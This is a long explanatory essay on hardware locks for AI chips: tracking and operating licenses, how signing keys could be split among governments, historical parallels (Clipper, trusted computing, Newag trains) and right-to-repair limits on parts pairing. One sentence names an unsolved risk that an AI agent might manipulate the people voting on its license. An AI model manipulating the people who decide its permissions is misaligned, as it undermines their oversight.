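American rules also don't apply to every supplier. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The article, by a former congressman, opposes all three chip measures and compares them with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and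 advertising them as free of US restrictions.

Chips may not follow the same pattern, at least at first. The historian Chris Miller told Transformer in 2025 that Nvidia's newest chips were still far better than anything China could make, and smugglers would not take such risks if their customers were satisfied with the alternatives. Tracking also burdens a lawful buyer less than a switch that could shut down its data center. The satellite comparison is a more convincing argument against such a switch than against tracking, because the switch would make a foreign buyer depend on continued permission from Washington.

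The June text would let Commerce respond if foreign chips become competitive. Commerce would compare them with American chips every year. It could waive the tracking requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with the volume of foreign chips. Before granting a waiver, it would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

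## Who would hold the keys, and who would check them?

The Chip Security Act would not require operating licenses. The stricter bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027 would, and if Congress passed it, someone would have to sign those licenses. A locked chip checks only that the signature is valid, so it would run whether the signer followed the law, took a bribe or stole the key. Whoever controls the private key therefore decides which chips run.

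Petrie's design for embedded off-switches doesn't specify who would hold the signing keys, though he mentions that it could be a national regulator or the members of an international agreement. Other proposals would give control to the manufacturer, one government, several governments together, or the chip's owner under published rules.

### The manufacturer or one government

The manufacturer already has much of this power because it signs the firmware, and it could probably start issuing licenses soonest. But it would be policing its own customers. It could lose future sales by refusing a license, and it could threaten to refuse licenses to customers who also buy from a rival.

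Nvidia's tracking program is an early form of oversight by the manufacturer. Its software checks a chip's location using servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World. CBS News reports that the company has also created a chief compliance officer position, which answers to Huang and the board. The Commerce Department can audit the results, but the people applying the rules work for the company that profits from the sales.

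A democratic government answers to its own voters and courts, but foreign buyers would have much less protection. Foster thinks the rest of the free world would not accept an American president deciding alone whose chips keep running. He says scientists who have worked in Europe and Asia now distrust the US government more than he would once have believed. Ansari considers this the main objection to disabling chips remotely, because the ability to do so would give one state leverage that many others would reject.

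The government of the country where the chip is used could sign the licenses instead. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that it might abuse this power over individual users, for example by refusing to license the chips of a newspaper that criticizes it. A region lock, which would let a chip run only near an authorized landmark server, would be harder to abuse because the server's operator could choose where chips worked but could not single out one user within an area.

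### Any four of six

Foster would divide the key among six countries so that any four could issue a license. He has in mind the countries that control essential steps in making AI chips, such as the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan.

A simple line shows how to split a key. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line

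$$y = 7 + 5x.$$

The countries receive the line's heights at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two can draw the line through their points and find its height at $x = 0$, which is 7. One country alone cannot, because lines through a single point can have any height there. For four of six, the line becomes a curve that takes four points to determine. (Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only remainders, as RSA does.)

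Combining the pieces of a split key re-creates the whole key in one place, where someone could copy it. To avoid this, each country could keep its own key, and the chip could count valid signatures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes this kind of multisignature approval for starting the largest training runs.

Under Foster's rule, four governments would have to collude to license a chip that should be off. But any three could shut down every chip by withholding their signatures, because only three signers would remain. In general, if $k$ of $n$ key holders must approve a license, the number who can block it is

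$$n - k + 1.$$

For six key holders, the possible rules are:

| Signatures needed for a license | Refusals that stop every chip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to seven, so a rule that makes improper licenses harder to issue also makes it easier to cut off lawful owners. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from all or a majority of the governments involved. Aarne and Petrie describe the opposite extreme, in which one major state's signature is enough and chips stop only if every state refuses. That rule protects owners best, but one friendly government could keep a smuggler's chips running.

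Countries could also have different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to demand enough votes to block new rules alone, since the others might otherwise agree to slow down a type of chip or AI model that mainly that state uses. (They put the number at $n - k$, which is one too few. If two of six votes are missing, the other four are still enough.)

Foster wants the system to survive the loss of a member, and mentions that a war could remove Taiwan's government. A four-of-six rule would still work with two members gone, but the remaining four would all have to agree, so each would have a veto. Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs, and no settled answer on how to choose the signatories or what to do when one doesn't respond.

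### Two countries

With two countries and two required signatures, the number who can block is

$$2 - 2 + 1 = 1.$$

Because chips would need signatures from both governments, either government could stop every chip by withholding its own, as the AI Futures Project intends in *Plan A*. With two signers, the only alternative is to require one signature, and then neither country could stop the other's chips.

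A veto is useful if the aim is to let either side halt a dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the argument that AI development could affect everyone, so perhaps it should need the consent of every major party. But a veto would also let each government threaten to shut down its rival's data centers in a dispute over tariffs. A government that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips could do more damage, because it could refuse to sign and disable its rival's chips while its own kept running.

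Adding a third bloc and requiring only two of the three signatures would mean no single bloc had a veto. But any two blocs could then work together to make demands of the third.

For systems that enforce detailed rules, Aarne and Petrie would make changing the rules harder than keeping the chips running. New rules would need every government's signature and would expire after perhaps three months. If the governments couldn't agree on replacements, a majority could extend the old rules.

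If one government could sign an extension alone, it might publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. One remedy is to keep each government's key inside a guarded processor that numbers everything it signs and blocks conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details.

### The owner, under public rules

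Petrie and colleagues would let different FlexHEG systems be controlled by different parties, from the chip's owner to a group of states. An owner who holds the only key can remove any restriction, so owner control suits voluntary promises. A cloud company could use it to prove to customers what its chips were running. In a version limited to verification, the chip would report facts but never stop working, and the owner could refuse any request for a report. Governments would have to punish violations by other means.

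Another option is to let the authorities write new rules but let owners refuse them. Owners would then install only updates that gave them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet. It would protect owners from abusive demands, but the authorities could not tighten the rules if researchers discovered a new danger.

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, came up with the original idea for FlexHEG. In the talk *flexHEG*, he accepts that governments should be able to block certain computations, but only under policies they have disclosed. He says they must have no "secret lever" for shutting down an owner's work, and no future firmware update should let them spy on the owner covertly. The signatories could vote to change who signs, so one government could start the system and later share control. They could also permanently give up the power to impose certain restrictions.

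A published rule could still be unfair, for example if it slowed down one country's favorite type of chip. Davidad also wants the authorities to be able to change policies about every ten minutes so that they can respond to an AI emergency, but this would leave owners almost no time to object.

Chandra and colleagues would instead consult the people whom a particular AI agent affects. Each person spends credits for or against the agent, and the system adds up the square roots of the amounts on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who spend 4 credits each would score

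$$(5 \times \sqrt{4})^2 = 100,$$

while one opponent who spends 36 would score only 36. The agent would get its signed license even though the opponent spent more. The scheme is not meant for agents that could cause catastrophic harm, and the main unsolved problem is that an agent might manipulate the voters.

### Stolen and lost keys

Extra copies of a license key reduce the risk of losing it, which would stop every chip permanently, but they increase the risk of theft. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen. With three copies in different cities, the chance of losing them all is

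$$0.01^3 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. But the chance that a thief gets at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 0.03,$$

or 3%. Petrie would encrypt the backups, but someone must then protect the key that decrypts them.

Splitting the key reduces the risks of both theft and loss. If six countries each held one share, with a 1% chance of it being stolen and a 1% chance of it being lost, a thief would have about a 1 in 7 million chance of getting the four shares needed to use the key. The countries would lose the key only if at least three shares were lost, a chance of about 1 in 51,000. These figures assume that the thefts and losses are independent. If all six countries stored their shares in the same product, a flaw in it could expose every share at once.

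Petrie also recommends hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the key. They make copying the key much harder, but an official with access to the module could still use it to sign an improper license. Requiring several parties to sign guards against this.

Separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft. If a million chips were divided among 100 keys, each key would control 10,000 chips, the number Petrie wants to keep out of an attacker's hands. With 1,000 keys, a stolen key could unlock only 1,000 chips. But the keys would have to be stored in different places, or one break-in could expose them all.

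Theft of the key would be hard to undo. Petrie's design fixes the public key in the chip's wiring, so the key holder can't cancel a stolen key the way a manufacturer can with Caliptra's fuses.

### Enforcement after the sale

Supporters accept these risks because a seller usually loses control of a chip after selling it. Foster describes a data center in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and approved. When the inspectors returned a week or two later, it was empty. Location checks could have revealed the move, but a license would also have let someone stop the chips from working.

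Foster has suggested that license renewals would also help enforce reporting rules, and Scher and Thiergart note that renewals could depend on a chip's location or its compliance with limits. A government that suspects a company of hiding something usually has to investigate and prove its case while the company carries on, but under licensing the company would have to satisfy the government to keep its chips running.

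Refusing licenses could also help rival states trust each other. A government might move chips to a hidden data center and claim to have lost them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the other parties could agree never to license the missing chips again. This would not harm a government that was telling the truth.

Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system for controlling computing could be badly abused, but they expect governments to adopt one only if convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology. In that case, they argue, governments would impose some oversight anyway, and FlexHEG might offer more privacy and give more countries a say. This defense is reasonable for a system adopted in response to an agreed danger, but much weaker for one that governments introduce to catch smugglers and later extend.

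### Vipra's objections

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, the policy researcher Vipra warns of function creep, the gradual use of a tool for purposes beyond its original one. For example, police may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance.

Foster presents licenses as a way to disable smuggled chips, but his long-term goal is for international conferences to set the conditions for running advanced chips at all. He says this openly, so lawmakers can consider it before they vote. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists other reasons to withhold a license, including a chip's link to a "disallowed actor," a phrase that could cover almost anyone a government dislikes.

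Vipra also expects commercial abuse. A government could use the controls to favor certain companies, and chip designers could dictate how businesses and universities train their models. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a newcomer that lost its licenses would have trouble finding another supplier.

Vipra's objection about international trust is harder to answer with a better lock. Supporters hope that locked chips will help rivals verify each other's promises. Vipra replies that countries need some trust before they can agree to this, and that controls imposed by one side reduce it. If the US required the locks, other countries could not confirm that it wasn't also making unlocked chips or keeping a back door for itself. They would have more reason to develop their own chips, as China has done under US export controls. The locks might then fail to restrain the countries they targeted,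 while governments and companies kept their new powers over everyone else.

Splitting the key would answer some of these objections, because six governments are less likely than one to agree to punish a particular company. But countries outside the group would still have no vote. Aarne and Petrie would limit the system to specialized AI chips, excluding personal devices, and suggest that countries write protections against abuse into their laws or constitutions.

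### The Clipper chip

In 1993, the United States tried to introduce the NSA's Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that officials with legal authority could listen in. Because both agencies belonged to the same government, the split did little to reassure people who distrusted that government.

The encryption method was secret, which kept independent experts from checking it. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze nevertheless found a flaw in the system around it. Each call carried a block of data that officials needed in order to recover the key, and a 16-bit code was supposed to show whether anyone had altered the block. A code of that length has only

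$$2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

possible values, so a user could try false blocks until one passed the check. The call would still be encrypted, but officials could not decode it.

Critics also pointed out that foreign companies could sell secure phones without the chip. By 1996 the project had ended, and the only significant buyer had been the US Department of Justice.

A lock on AI chips would differ from Clipper in two ways. The Clipper keys let officials listen to private conversations, whereas a license key only lets its holder decide whether a machine runs. Customers could also avoid Clipper by buying another phone, but a company that needs the best AI chips has few alternatives, so a lock on those chips would be more likely to survive in the market and its abuses would be harder to escape.

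### China questions Nvidia

The prospect of such a lock caused a dispute in 2025. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. Washington had agreed to let sales resume about two weeks earlier, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*.

The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia could track its chips and shut them down remotely. It also referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking, which had led to the Chip Security Act that May. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports that the regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia for supporting documents.

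Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The next week its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He cites the Clipper chip to argue that built-in government access creates a single point of failure and destroys users' confidence. He says a phone's remote-wipe feature is different because it is optional and the user controls it.

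Reber's warning about hackers applies better to an off command than to an operating license. A hacker who stole a license key could keep chips running, but could not use the key to stop them. But an attack that kept the licensing service offline longer than the licenses lasted would stop every chip that depended on it. Reber notes that Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where a shutdown could be dangerous.

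He also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Foster and Davidad would tell owners about the lock, but a mandatory lock would not need the owners' consent. Nvidia first offered its location software as an optional update, but now requires some foreign cloud providers to use it.

The denial didn't end the dispute. By August 12, 2025, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, particularly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A year later, Nvidia's revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centers was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Fear of back doors was probably only one reason for the drop, since the US had restricted sales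 and China wanted to build its own chip industry.

Nvidia's denial was hard to verify because outsiders cannot freely inspect its designs. For a system that several countries must trust, Aarne and Petrie suggest an open design, with experts from rival countries questioning each choice. An open design might still not satisfy everyone, because people have suspected the NSA of hiding subtle weaknesses even in published encryption standards.

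If suspicion remained too strong, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would run only if the two agreed. Neither bloc could then secretly unlock the chip through a back door in its own processor. But either processor could stop the chip by giving a different answer, so a back door could still work as a kill switch.

### Notice, appeal and logs

A company that depended on operating licenses would need legal protection against losing them unfairly. The key holder would have to publish its rules in enough detail for owners to know in advance whether they qualified. It would also have to give notice and reasons before refusing a renewal, and an independent body would have to hear appeals.

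A dead man's switch makes this harder because the key holder can refuse a license simply by not replying. The owner may not know whether they rejected the request, lost it or never read it. The law could require the key holder to answer every request by a fixed deadline, with either a license or a signed refusal that the owner could challenge.

The appeal would also have to be quick. Suppose a company had seven days left on its license when the key holder refused to renew it, and an appeal took 30 days. The company's chips would stand idle for 23 days even if it won. The key holder could avoid this by extending the license until the appeal was decided. In an emergency, it might be allowed to stop the chips first, but it would have to justify the decision within a few days.

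Logs would let outsiders check what the key holder had done. Each entry could record the request, the decision, the reason, the names of the signers and a hash of the previous entry. Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to change all the later hashes, which auditors with an earlier copy would notice. If inspectors found a chip running on a license missing from the log, they would know that someone had signed the license secretly or stolen the key. Full entries would reveal how many chips each company had, so the public might see only totals, while courts and auditors saw everything.

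Appeals would be more complicated if several governments shared the key. Under Foster's four-of-six rule, a court in one member country could order its own government to sign, but the company would still need three signatures from governments outside the court's authority. The six countries would need a joint tribunal and a binding promise to follow its rulings. Ansari found that proposals for governments to share the power to disable chips are not yet that detailed.

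## What would owners of locked machines lose?

Even with published rules and quick appeals, the owner of a locked machine could not override the lock. Programmers and security researchers raised this objection long before anyone proposed locking AI chips, when Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD planned to build attestation and related controls into ordinary PCs under the name "trusted computing."

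### The argument over trusted computing

In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) described a plan for a monitoring chip that would take a hash of a PC's hardware and software at start-up. The chip would release the keys to protected files and programs if the hash matched an approved state, but withhold them if the owner had changed something important. The PC would still run other software, but a film company could restrict its films to machines with an approved player.

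Owners could turn the system off, but Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, expected the cost of doing so to become intolerable. His example was a law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office with a free rival. In 2003 it could install the new programs, retrain its staff and convert its files. Once it had received protected documents from a thousand clients, it would also need a signed certificate from each of them to switch. Microsoft could then raise its prices, because leaving would cost the firm even more. European law allowed competitors to study Microsoft's file formats, but they still could not read the files without the keys.

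Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing." In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he objected that the keys would be kept secret from the machine's owner and that the machine would download new rules after the sale. A buyer who had studied and accepted the restrictions could find different ones a year later.

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, the novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that banning one program requires control over everything a computer runs. He thought experience with simpler machines misled lawmakers into seeing such a ban as removing a feature. They can ban hands-free phones in cars, for example, and the cars still work. Doctorow compared computers to wheels instead, because nobody can make a wheel that is useless only to bank robbers.

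Anderson had warned that by 2008 owners might be unable to turn trusted computing off, but that didn't happen on PCs. In 2015 Stallman judged the Trusted Platform Module, the chip that came out of the plan, harmless and a total failure at enforcing copy protection. By 2022 he no longer considered it harmless, because the newer version supported remote attestation.

Anderson's prediction fits phones better. Google offers app makers a service that checks whether a phone runs an official version of Android. Stallman reports that some banking apps therefore don't work on GrapheneOS, a modified version, so owners who install it may have to give up their bank's app.

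### Must a lock hide something?

Doctorow also argued that a maker who restricts what a computer can run must hide something from its owner. Nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except one, so a restricted machine is a complete computer that comes with an extra program to watch for forbidden ones. Doctorow called this extra program spyware. The owner could delete it if she could find it and controlled the machine, so the maker has to hide it or prevent her from stopping it.

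Doctorow (2012) reports in *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* that Sony put hidden software on 6 million music CDs to stop people from copying the songs. The software altered the operating system to hide itself from the list of running programs. Doctorow adds that anyone who hijacked a feature like this could also act without the owner's knowledge.

Doctorow's argument works well for copy protection. A film player has to decrypt the film in the viewer's home, so the machine must contain the key and hide it from the viewer. But a signature lock doesn't need to hide anything, because the machine needs only the public key. His 2012 claim that attackers always break these locks almost immediately was also too strong, since the Xbox One's hardware lock lasted more than 12 years.

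Attestation requires the chip's private key, which the maker has to keep secret from the owner. FlexHEG's policies would be published, so owners would know which rules applied, but it would still need such a key. Stallman objects to attestation even when the reports are true, because people living under an oppressive power sometimes need to hide what they are doing.

By 2012 Doctorow had come to favor the Trusted Platform Module, according to the Long Now Foundation (2012), which hosted one of his talks. He distinguished "lockdown" from "certainty." Under lockdown, the chip comes with a list of trusted signers and blocks everyone else's software. Under certainty, the owner writes the list, the chip shows her who signed each start-up program, and she decides what to run. Both can use the same hardware and published specification.

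Published rules therefore answer the complaint about secrecy, provided owners can confirm that the chip follows them, but they don't answer the complaint about control. In *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, Stallman offers a test of control, which is that the user must be able to replace any software that someone else can replace. The iPhone's operating system fails this test because Apple can replace it and the owner can't, while its Boot ROM passes because nobody can change it. An operating-license lock wired permanently into a chip would also pass, even though the owner would need someone's permission every few days, so a test for AI chips would have to cover permissions as well as software.

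### The trains that would not start

Security researchers in Poland say they found a hidden lock in passenger trains made by Newag, which denies it. In 2017 Newag delivered 11 of its Impuls trains to Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator. The railway asked for bids on a major inspection in 2021. Newag was one of three bidders, but the railway chose SPS, an independent workshop, according to Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025).

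In April 2022, seven months after signing the contract, SPS still could not start the trains. A working train also stopped when workers coupled it to one that wouldn't start, according to RAILTARGET. Another Impuls stopped in a workshop in Szczecin. More than half the trains were out of service, so the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but there was no mention of one in the 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS faced penalties of several thousand zloty a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

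The researchers got trains running again and reported several mechanisms that would stop them. One was a counter that blocked a train after it had stood idle for too many days. Another used GPS to detect that the train was at an independent workshop, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). Rollingstock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* adds that, according to the researchers, the code blocked trains after a million kilometers.

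Newag says it has never built in anything to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that maintenance is only about 5% of its business and that unreliable trains would lose it new orders. It says the railway and SPS never obtained a license for the control software, and that SPS took on work it wasn't equipped to do. It also suggests that tampering caused faults in the trains and endangered passengers.

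Tampering by Dragon Sector is a poor explanation for the original failures. By Newag's own account, SPS turned to the researchers because it couldn't start the trains, and their work got the trains running. Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the company has acknowledged the researchers did not modify the software. A missing license could explain why SPS lacked the right tools, but not why the software would check for a competitor's workshop. Newag says an independent audit found no such mechanisms, but Newag commissioned the audit itself.

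Newag sued SPS and individual members of Dragon Sector, and the first hearing took place on August 28, 2024. By March 2026 it was demanding more than 6.4 million zloty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, according to Spider's Web. In Gdańsk it wanted another 5.1 million, partly for harm to its reputation. The two claims total about €2.7 million. Security specialists see the lawsuits as an attempt to frighten other researchers into silence.

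SPS has planned a counterclaim, and Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* describes an audit that began in March 2024 and concerns another region's contract for 17 Newag trains.

By May 2026 Newag had also asked parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, a member who had raised the allegations in committee and on social media. wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki* reports that the company wanted to take her to court, but the committee due to consider the request canceled its meeting. Matysiak says she has a duty to ask about passenger safety and state control of train software, according to Super Biznes' *Newag chce uchylenia immunitetu posłanki Matysiak! W tle afera z pociągami Impuls*. The cases against SPS and Dragon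 Sector were still going on.

Whatever the courts decide, the railway owned trains that would not move and could not find the reason in their documentation. If the conditions for stopping them had been published, the railway could have refused to buy the trains, or challenged the first stoppage without hiring anyone to reverse-engineer the software.

### When the maker changes the terms

An owner can lose the use of a machine even if its maker has hidden nothing. Revolv sold a $300 hub that let people control lights and other household devices from a phone. Nest, a company owned by Google's parent, bought Revolv in 2014 and shut down its servers in May 2016. The hubs depended on those servers, so they stopped working although nothing inside them had broken.

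Chips that need operating licenses would depend on the key holder in the same way. A key holder that was closing down could sign a final, very large license for each chip, but in Petrie's main design the chip would lose its allowance the next time it restarted.

A maker that stays in business can also change the terms. Android phones have long let owners install apps from outside Google's store, which is why Doctorow contrasted them with the iPhone. In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones would block apps whose developers had not registered with Google and verified their identities. It scheduled the change for September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and for 2027 onward elsewhere.

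F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, said Google's requirement that developers register would end the project in its existing form. Google later promised an exception for experienced users, which it described in March 2026. Owners must go through several warnings, restart the phone and wait a day before installing apps from unregistered developers. Owners can still choose to install these apps, but Google decides how difficult that is, including on phones already sold.

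### What owners gain

Google's reason for the change is malware. It said in 2025 that it had found more than 50 times as much malware in apps from the internet as in its own store. That is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how much registration would help, since criminals can use false identities. Registration would at least slow banned developers from returning under new names. The one-day wait also gives people time to think if a scammer on the phone is telling them to install an app.

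Anderson doubted that trusted computing would stop viruses, because many of them worked by misusing approved programs such as Microsoft Office. Secure boot does protect the software those programs run on. This matters because, as Doctorow points out, malware in control of a computer could turn on its camera, record passwords or operate connected machines.

Locks can also make stolen goods less valuable. In September 2013 Apple added a lock that stops anyone from reactivating a stolen iPhone without the owner's password. Officials reported in 2015 that iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the year after the lock was added. Other changes in crime or policing may have contributed, and thieves can still sell some of the parts.

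A lock may benefit someone other than the machine's current owner. Anderson cites the computer scientist Roger Needham's example of a car's odometer, which a seller should not be able to wind back. A lock on it protects the next buyer. Someone who rents a computer in a data center can also benefit from attestation, because it can show whether the computer's owner has changed the software. The renter relies on the machine to keep a key secret from its owner, which is the feature Stallman objects to.

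Stallman accepts much of what supporters say about the benefits of locked machines, but thinks people can get those benefits in other ways. The Mac partly supports his view, because its user can relax the start-up checks. But a scammer may talk the user into relaxing them, and a check that anyone holding a phone could turn off would not deter a thief. Theft protection needs a lock that only the rightful owner can open, which is still different from one that only the maker can open.

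### Would AI-chip locks reach home computers?

Few people own a data center, so what most people would lose depends on which chips the law covered. In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to critics who said that the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would lead to a surveillance state. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he notes that the plan's rules mainly cover chip factories, companies that buy AI chips, and data centers. All would have to register and accept inspections. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so a cheaper laptop or phone can't contain one.

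Alexander compares the rules with those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and keep records, yet a month's supply costs only $14. He admits the system also causes shortages and missed prescriptions. A similar failure could stop work at a company with locked chips.

People could try to avoid the rules by linking many ordinary devices. *Plan A* estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most advanced) would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Slow connections and limited memory make small chips far less useful together than their total computing power suggests. Alexander says the largest training run spread across distant machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. He thinks even the Chinese government could not secretly take over enough consumer devices.

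The plan would not require anyone to have a license for a laptop. It would cover consumer devices only if their production were on course to reach about twice today's level. Alexander expects that to happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI speeds up the economy. Governments might then limit production with tradable permits, which would work like a tax on buyers, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so they could not train AI.

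Many readers were not reassured. One, replying on Astral Codex Ten, described a home computer built in 2016 from old server parts, which were much cheaper than new ones of the same power. This reader worried less about losing a laptop than about having to register a home server, and particularly feared a redesigned chip that controlled what its owner could do. They already bought AMD graphics cards to avoid Nvidia's mining limiter.

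Others doubted that governments could keep AI chips separate from graphics chips, which do similar arithmetic. If manufacturers designed chips to fall just below the legal limit, regulators would have to widen the definition. Defenders answered that AI chips are already specialized enough for officials to recognize from their specifications, and that laws often draw arbitrary lines. One reader looked into renting out a gaming card for AI work and found it would earn only a few dollars a month, hardly more than the electricity would cost.

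The defenders have the better case for today's hardware, but a fixed limit would cover more people as chips became cheaper. If Anyone Builds It's *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, from the website of a book on the danger of superintelligent AI, suggests barring individuals from owning more than about eight unmonitored H100s. At the $30,000 per chip it assumes, eight cost $240,000. Alexander says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. If that continued for ten years, the same computing power would cost

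$$\$240{,}000 \times 0.7^{10} \approx \$6{,}800,$$

which some people already spend on a home computer. Cheaper chips might still lack the fast memory and connections that make H100s good at training.

The estimated share of consumer devices required could shrink too. If the number of devices doubled and better algorithms cut the computation needed to a tenth, the share would fall from 5–10% to 0.25–0.5%. That would still be tens of millions of devices, too many to link easily in secret, but the safety margin would be much smaller.

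One reader suggested restricting only hardware too powerful to run from an ordinary household outlet, and raising the limit as technology improved. This would leave home computers unrestricted if the danger came only from having far more computing power than everyone else. But if a model above a certain level of ability were dangerous in anyone's hands, the limit would have to stop rising, and would eventually cover home computers too.

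Redesigning chips might avoid the need for licenses, but *Plan A* would need chips that could still run games and edit video while being bad at training AI. Blocking particular calculations would be difficult, as Nvidia found when cryptocurrency miners got around its limiter. Restricting memory or the speed of connections between chips might be more reliable, but would also slow some scientific and creative work.

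Doctorow conceded in 2012 that official control of software in aircraft and nuclear plants might be less likely to spread elsewhere, because both already face inspections unlike those in other industries. Large AI data centers could become a similar special case. Vipra is more concerned about the precedent for ownership. She cites the law professors Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz, who describe how sellers use licenses to keep control of digital goods that people think they have bought. Under an operating license, a company that had paid $40,000 for a chip would still need continuing permission to use it.

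## What does right-to-repair law demand of locked devices?

Right-to-repair laws return some of this control to owners, mainly so they can fix what they have bought. Most require manufacturers to share the parts, tools and manuals that their own repair networks use. Some also require them to share the software that makes a locked machine accept a repair, and three US states restrict locks on replacement parts.

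### A screen that fits but doesn't work

Parts pairing means using software to tie a component to one device. Suppose a phone's original screen has a chip with the serial number 5001, and the phone stores that number. The owner cracks the screen, and a repair shop replaces it with screen 7342 from an identical phone. The new screen plugs in and shows a picture, but when the phone compares its number with the stored one, they don't match.

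Depending on the maker's software, the phone might ignore the new screen's touch sensor, turn off a feature such as automatic color adjustment, or keep warning that the screen may not be genuine. With a new battery, it might stop reporting battery wear. The repair is complete only when someone with the right software replaces 5001 with 7342 in the phone's record.

Pairing is a whitelist with one entry for each part. A skilled repairer might get around the simplest version by copying the old screen's number onto the new screen's chip. But if the phone accepts a new number only with the maker's signature, the maker must approve each repair, much as Apple approves each software update.

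### The limits in Oregon and Colorado

Oregon's legislature passed the first US ban on parts pairing in March 2024, according to Engadget's *Oregon’s new Right to Repair bill targets anti-repair practices*. "Ban" is too strong a word, however. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024), a maker can still give every part a number and record it, but can't use pairing to:

- stop an owner or independent shop from installing or using a working replacement part, even one the maker hasn't approved
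- reduce the device's functions or performance
- show misleading warnings about unidentified parts that the owner can't immediately dismiss.

In the example, the phone could record that screen 7342 had replaced screen 5001 and accurately tell the owner about the change. But the new screen would have to work as well as the old one.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) adopted almost the same limits two months later. It explicitly lets makers use pairing to record and display a device's repairs, which could help second-hand buyers. Makers can also pair a separate fingerprint reader or other biometric sensor, because a tampered sensor might let the wrong person unlock the device. This exception doesn't cover a whole screen with a fingerprint reader built into it. Oregon has a different exception, which lets software reduce a battery's functions if the battery overheats.

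Oregon's limits on pairing apply to devices first made and first sold after January 1, 2025, and Colorado's to those after January 1, 2026. Owners of older devices may therefore still have trouble with paired parts, although makers have to supply tools and manuals for many of those devices. Both states leave out video game consoles, medical devices and motor vehicles. (Oregon also leaves out electric toothbrushes.)

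### Software to finish the repair

Oregon's right-to-repair law defines a "tool" to include software that programs or pairs a new part, or does anything else needed to restore a device to full function, because a working part is little use to a shop that can't calibrate it. Makers must provide both this software and manuals, including any passwords needed for a repair, free of charge. They must also sell parts on terms as good as those they give their authorized repairers.

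The duty covers only what the maker already provides to authorized repairers. A maker that does all its own repairs still has this duty, because Oregon law counts it as its own authorized repairer. But if the maker only replaces whole circuit boards and never supplies the individual chips, an independent shop can't demand the chips.

Colorado has a stronger rule for some locked machines. If a repair disables an electronic security lock on a tractor or powered wheelchair, the maker must supply whatever the owner or an independent shop needs to reset it. The rule expressly excludes phones, laptops and other digital electronics. Makers of those products must still supply ordinary repair software, but neither Oregon nor Colorado requires them to provide tools that would override an owner's anti-theft or privacy settings without permission.

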